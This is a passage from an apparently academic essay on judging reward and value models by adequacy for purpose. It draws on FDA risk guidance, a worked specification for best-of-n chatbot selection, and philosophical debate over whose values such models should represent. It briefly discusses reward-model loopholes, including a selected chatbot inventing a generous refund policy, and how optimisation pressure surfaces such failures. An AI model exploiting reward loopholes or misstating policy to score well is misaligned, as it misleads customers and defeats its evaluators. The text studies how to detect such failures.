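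These are two tasks with one to eight training runs per reward, and the researchers knew which failure to look for. The method can't predict a failure that nobody has named or that doesn't occur in the sample. If a loophole occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs, about 95% of 512-output samples would contain no example of it. Long training can also produce new behaviour, which reweighting old outputs can't predict.

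The study nevertheless clearly shows that adequacy depends on purpose. Robometer made the robot open the right drawer more often, but also the wrong one, so it was adequate only if the increase in wrong openings didn't matter for the purpose.

### How the FDA ties evidence to use

A hospital and a toy company would need different amounts of evidence about such a robot. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, systematically matches the evidence a model needs to how the model will be used. It covers AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, but not those used for drug discovery or routine office work.

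The guidance has seven steps. A company states the question the model should help answer, defines the context of use and assesses the model's risk. It then plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. Risk depends on the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision.

Two invented examples show how this works. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The decision would depend on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and risk are all high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks images of them for the correct volume. A wrong volume could also have serious consequences, but the manufacturer separately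 measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria and more detailed documentation for higher-risk models. Test data should be independent of the development data and relevant to the context of use. If people will work with the model, the company should test how well they perform together. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can gather more, change the model, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by using other evidence. It can also revise or reject the context of use. If the model changes later, the company may need to repeat some of the tests.

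The guidance's two factors apply easily to value models, though it doesn't discuss them. A reward model that suggests answers to a human agent has less influence than one that drives a training run whose outputs nobody reads. The two models could therefore need quite different amounts of testing for the same error.

In mid-2026, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the framework as a draft, and Drug Discovery News listed it as pending finalisation. Even a final version would only be a recommendation. In July, the agency's drug centre added guidance on AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), published the same month, described uncertainty about the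 pace of the agency's AI work after the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. In November, FDA (2026) still called advancing a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

### A worked specification

A company with several kinds of evidence still has to decide whether, taken together, they are sufficient. Parker observes that evaluators often leave this step implicit. Haasnoot and colleagues accepted their model of the Rhine delta after answering yes to a series of questions, but didn't explain why those answers were sufficient. A company can write down its thresholds before testing, which makes them harder to relax after a disappointing result, though the decision still requires judgement.

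The following invented specification is for a company that wants to use a reward model to select its chatbot's answers about orders and refunds.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers get better answers than the chatbot gives without selection, and very few answers misstate company policy |
| Users | Engineers run the selection; customers receive answers that no employee has read |
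| Method | Draw 16 answers from a fixed chatbot and send the one with the highest score |
| Circumstances | Questions in English, under the current refund policy |
| Pressure limit | n = 16, or at most 1.8 nats; no training on the scores |
| Accepted failure rate | At most 1 misstatement in 200 answers, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence on failures | At most 2 misstatements in the selected answers to 1,260 randomly chosen recent questions |
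| Evidence on quality | Staff who don't know which is which prefer the selected answer to a random one from the same 16 in at least 55% of 400 comparisons |
| Evidence from a harder search | No misstatement among the winners of best-of-1,000 on 100 questions |
| Changes that void the result | A larger n, a new chatbot, reward model or prompt, another language, a new refund policy, or any training on the scores |

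If the true failure rate were 1 in 200, the 1,260 answers would contain about six misstatements on average, and the company would see two or fewer only 5% of the time. It could get the same confidence from 598 answers with no misstatements. But a system that makes one misstatement in 1,000 answers would fail that shorter test 45% of the time, compared with 13% for the longer one. The 55% threshold for quality allows for a margin of about 5 points, so a pass is good evidence of a real improvement over random choice.

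The reward model with the refund flaw described earlier would clearly fail. The chatbot invents a generous refund policy once in 1,000 draws, so best-of-16 would send such an answer to 1.6% of customers. The company could expect about 20 misstatements in the main test and 63 among the 100 winners in the harder search. It could then reduce n to 4, which would lower the failure rate to 0.4%, or have an employee check every answer that mentions refunds. Either remedy changes the method, so the company would have to write a new specification and test again.

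A change in the refund policy is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the chatbot, the reward model and n all stay the same. Answers that were correct before may now misstate the policy, and the reward model may keep selecting them because it was trained on customers' earlier choices.

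## Who sets the purpose, and what is a value model supposed to represent?

A reward model could pass every test in that specification and still help the company cheat its customers. Suppose the refund policy denies refunds that the law requires. A reward model that picks clear, polite statements of that policy would still be adequate for the stated purpose, which was to give customers better answers that almost never misstate company policy. A critic would say that a standard is flawed if such a model can meet it.

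### A good tool for a bad purpose

A model can be adequate in Parker's sense even if it shouldn't be used. A lock pick can be adequate for burglary, and someone who wants to stop burglars has good reason to find out whether it is. A regulator would likewise want to know how well the reward model serves the unlawful policy, because customers lose more money the better it works.

Judging models by accuracy also doesn't settle what purpose they should serve. In the feed experiment on X, researchers removed hostile posts from some people's feeds and added them to others', using the same set of hostility scores, which was equally accurate for both.

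The standard therefore cannot settle on its own whether anyone should use a model. That decision also requires a judgement about the purpose, which Parker's definition takes as given. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that a model is good if using it has the desired effects, but that whose desires count is a political question for the people with a stake in the result. The choice of baseline is also a political question for them. They describe a system for reducing the number of people in jail before trial, which its evaluators compared with the courts' existing rule for setting priorities. They add that, in their experience, many organisations resist stating their current practice because it is embarrassing. If the company's staff used to grant lawful refunds despite the policy, a comparison with that practice would show customers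 losing out. LaCroix (2026) also asks how affected communities can contest or reshape such decisions.

### Writing ethical goals into the purpose

A purpose can include ethical requirements. In *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, Lusk and Elliott (2022) use this fact to clarify an old dispute about whether ethical and social values should influence which claims scientists accept.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. His example was the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A small sample might be enough evidence if the buckles will hold up trousers, but not if they will hold people in a car crash. Richard Jeffrey objected that a scientist might then have to accept and reject the same claim at once. Lusk and Elliott avoid this by replacing the claim with two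 others, that the batch is adequate for trouser belts and that it is adequate for seat belts. A scientist can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction.

They apply the same reasoning to the claim that dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, raise cancer rates in laboratory animals. The claim might be adequate for a chemical company screening a new process against its own sustainability goals. That would not make it adequate for federal regulation, which is meant to protect human health and the environment. An analysis that knowingly put health at risk could not be adequate for that purpose.

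Lusk and Elliott also discuss a quick method of chemical risk assessment that California tested. It made slightly more mistakes than the standard method, but the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while awaiting assessment. On Lusk and Elliott's account, a method must be both accurate enough and fast enough for effective regulation. Some philosophers would instead say that choosing the quick method would put social values above accuracy.

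The refund specification could similarly require that no answer talk a customer out of a refund that the law guarantees. The reward model would then fail, which testers could establish by checking answers against the law. But a company that wants to cheat its customers won't add this requirement. Lusk and Elliott accept that ethical values also help determine which purposes are appropriate, so their account allows for a judgement of purposes but doesn't provide one. In this case the judgement would have to come from legislators, regulators or customers.

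### One unfair answer and three targets

Even well-intentioned people may disagree about what a value model should represent. Suppose a team of five asks a chatbot who should work on the year's ten public holidays. Answer A assigns all ten to the newest colleague, and answer B assigns two to each person. If everyone votes for their own convenience, A wins four votes to one. A reward model trained on such votes from many teams would learn to predict an 80% chance that a voter prefers A. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of log 4, or about 1.4.

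| What the scores should represent | Is the model right to put A first? |
|---|---|
| What most people would choose | Yes |
| What is morally right | No, if A is unfair |
| A standard the team has agreed on | No, if they agreed to share holidays equally; yes, if they agreed to go by seniority |

If the target is people's choices, testers can easily check the model by comparing its predictions with new votes. But votes don't show how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose the burden of working n holidays is n². Answer A then imposes a total burden of 100, all on the one person who works ten holidays, while B has five people work two each, for a total of 5 × 4 = 20. A model of the team's welfare would put B first, although its builders could also say that it represents what people want.

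If the target is moral fact, A could be wrong even if all five colleagues voted for it, for instance because the newest one felt unable to object. Testing is much harder here because nobody has a set of answers known to be morally correct. Testers can use cases on which nearly everyone agrees after reflection, and examine the arguments on both sides of the others. On contested questions, they may be unable to tell whether the model is adequate.

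If the target is an agreed standard, trained people can apply it to a sample of answers and compare their verdicts with the model's. They also need to ask how the agreement came about. If four colleagues settled on seniority as the standard before the fifth arrived, the fifth never agreed to it.

Parker's view doesn't require choosing just one of these targets. Someone who wants to forecast a staff vote needs a model of people's choices, and the reward model may be adequate for that on any theory of ethics, but advising the team fairly requires a different target. Much of the disagreement about what value models should represent is therefore about what people should use them for.

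### Standards suited to a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social roles. In their view, people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so preferences are useful evidence about what matters to people, but satisfying them is not the final goal.

They also point out that raters who compare chatbot answers are usually judging what makes a good assistant, not saying what they want for themselves, because developers ask them which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. A colleague who would vote for A could still judge it a poor answer from a chatbot meant to advise the whole team. On this view, many reward models already learn the standards of a role, although their developers describe them as learning preferences.

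The difference affects whose answers to collect and how to combine them. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but poor evidence about whether the chatbot should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also warn that if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority's labels will almost certainly cause harm. Developers could instead choose raters from the groups most affected, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. In the holiday example, that last rule would probably favour B.

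Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In these tasks, people are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another, and one score can represent the result. A general assistant also has to handle choices where people can't say which option is better, and preferences that change over time. Their ideal assistant helps people make an informed choice in such cases without claiming to know the best option, and it refuses to harm others on a user's behalf. This argument supports judging value models by use, since the same kind of score can be adequate for a shopping tool but inadequate for a general assistant.

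### Thick models of value

A standard written in ordinary language can be too vague to apply. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot told to be helpful and a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both, but the word "helpful" doesn't settle which the chatbot should do.

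They propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. A thick model should meet three requirements:

- It should distinguish values from other influences on behaviour, such as addiction, passing fashion and social pressure.
- It should represent shared norms and collective goods as well as individual wants.
- It should include the reasons behind a value, so that people or machines can apply the value in new situations.

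Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts the form of sentences but not what people say with them. A list of preferences cannot include reasons, so it would record a society's rejection of slavery only as a change in taste, not as progress.

Their main working example is moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some participants who began with a biblical prohibition came to focus on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph that identifies the values people consider wisest. In a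 representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That figure is encouraging for anyone who wants a standard that people can accept when they disagree. It doesn't show that a value model built from the graph would score answers well, because the method doesn't turn the winning values into scores. The interviews could also steer participants. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system it becomes hard to separate people's own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted, and this concern seems to apply to their example too. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

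### Armstrong's two conditions

A single person's values can also conflict. Stuart Armstrong, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, considers how an AI system might turn one person's contradictory values into a consistent reward. He thinks that people have tried to do this too elegantly. The result is either a simple theory that ignores most of what the person cares about, such as one that counts only pleasure, or a thorough analysis of a tiny part of the problem. Armstrong would settle for an adequate account, which has to meet two conditions:

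- It doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values.
- Any strong value has a strong influence on the final reward, unless the person's other values point strongly the other way.

His example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Each value has a weight, which is how strongly the person holds it, and an endorsement of one or more rewards. A reward's total is the sum of each value's weight multiplied by its endorsement of that reward. Suppose liking bacon has a weight of 0.5, wanting to be slim has a weight of 0.8, and each has an endorsement of 1 for its own reward. The person also believes, with a weight of 0.3, that body weight is nothing to worry about. This value has an endorsement of −1 for slimness, so the total for slimness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the same as for bacon. The total can't fall below zero, because someone who doesn't care about being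 slim doesn't therefore want to be fat.

People also haven't formed views on some questions yet. In Armstrong's example, a person might oppose liposuction after hearing that lazy people use it to cheat, but favour it after hearing that efficient people use it to optimise. Armstrong would average over the ways the person's views might develop without manipulation by the AI system, and he acknowledges that defining those ways is an unsolved problem.

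Armstrong's "adequate" is narrower than Parker's, but his conditions could serve as a purpose in Parker's sense. The condition about disaster concerns outcomes, so whether an account meets it depends on how hard a system optimises for the resulting reward. An account that is safe for choosing among ten recipes might be disastrous for a system that plans someone's life. This condition is also easier to test than an exact match with the person's values, since people can often recognise a disaster without a complete theory of what they want. But it protects only the person whose values are being modelled, because Armstrong sets aside conflicts between people. An account of a man's values could therefore meet both conditions even if his strongest wish is to ruin his neighbour.

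### Papers that don't name a target

Many researchers do not say which target they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI system should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people rated outputs. Some papers reused preference data that other researchers had collected, and others replaced human raters with language models.

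These percentages are approximate. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but their kappa was only 0.22. The sample also favours preferences, because Smart and colleagues built it from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback. One of those four stated unusually openly that its method aligned GPT-3 to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

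If no one specifies whose values a model should represent, its adequacy is hard to assess, because testers need to know whose judgements to compare with its scores. A model that suits forty contractors may not suit the public.

Smart and colleagues would go further than naming the group. They draw on anthropology to argue that values get their meaning from particular social settings, and they criticise Schwartz's theory of basic values for treating values as fixed and universal. The value-based feed ranker described earlier used that theory. Their criticism may be right about human psychology, and the ranker may still be adequate, since participants could usually recognise feeds sorted by values they held. The criticism would matter more for a system that had to settle a dispute between communities.

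### When one group makes the data and another uses it

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, hold that people should judge data, like models, by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis challenges this account because one group may generate the data and another use them. Wallis's main example is research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the gut. A survey of over 700 researchers, *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025), found that difficulties with metadata, the records that describe a dataset, hindered many of them from reusing data.

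Applying the challenge to value models is an inference, based on how alike the situations look. Suppose a company that makes a voice assistant tells its raters to prefer short answers and publishes 100,000 of their comparisons. A developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model and puts it online. A housing charity downloads the model to choose among a chatbot's answers to tenants. The company knows about the instruction but has never heard of the charity. The charity understands what tenants need, but it doesn't know why the model favours short answers. The developer may know neither the tenants' needs nor the reason for the short answers. All three could act in good faith, and tenants could still get answers that leave out important deadlines.

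The challenge doesn't undermine Parker's definition, since the model either is or isn't adequate for the charity's purpose, but nobody is well placed to find out which. In the example, it would help if the company published its instructions to raters along with the data. But a later user may need a fact that nobody thought to record, and the microbiome survey suggests that keeping good records is difficult.

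The charity could also ignore the model's history and test it directly by having housing lawyers check the answers it selects for 300 typical questions. That would work reasonably well for best-of-4. It would be much weaker evidence if the charity wanted to train a chatbot on the scores, because training could make answers far shorter than any in the test. Knowing about the instruction would then be very valuable, because the testers would know what to look for. Wallis's challenge is therefore most serious where optimisation is strong.

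Data makers can still sensibly check things that matter for almost any purpose, such as whether the file records the raters' choices correctly. But this partly departs from adequacy for purpose, because the makers would be using a general standard of quality.

De Unánue and Sobrino go further than Wallis and hold that models are not transferable between organisations at all. This seems too strong for reward models, at least for best-of-n, where people can use public benchmark scores to learn something useful about a model they didn't build. Their position fits reinforcement learning better, because its results are more weakly linked to those scores.

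### Whether users who disagree can share a model

Suppose 60% of a writing tool's users want blunt criticism and 40% want gentle criticism. A reward model that gives each answer one score will favour the blunt answers. The model may be adequate if the purpose is to give most users what they prefer. If the purpose is to make each user very likely to get what they prefer, no single ranking of the answers can achieve it, and collecting more data from the same users won't help.

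The users could still share part of a model. One program could rate how blunt and how gentle each answer is, and each user could set their own weights, as people did in the feed experiments. They would have to agree roughly on what counts as gentle, but not on how much gentleness matters.

Separate weights don't help when everyone has to share one result, as the team of five must with its holiday rota. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. The five team members might never agree on the best rota but still accept a rule that nobody works more than three holidays. A value model that checks rotas against this rule could be adequate for all of them, while a model meant to identify the best rota would have no target that they all accept.

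When people can't agree even on a rule, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that they would agree to under fair conditions. This avoids a negotiation, but whoever works out the hypothetical agreement has to decide what counts as fair. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can simply run its own. That leaves systems that place heavy burdens on people who object to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Without those standards, whoever deploys the system sets its purpose for everyone, and a finding that its value model is adequate gives the people who object no reason to accept the system.
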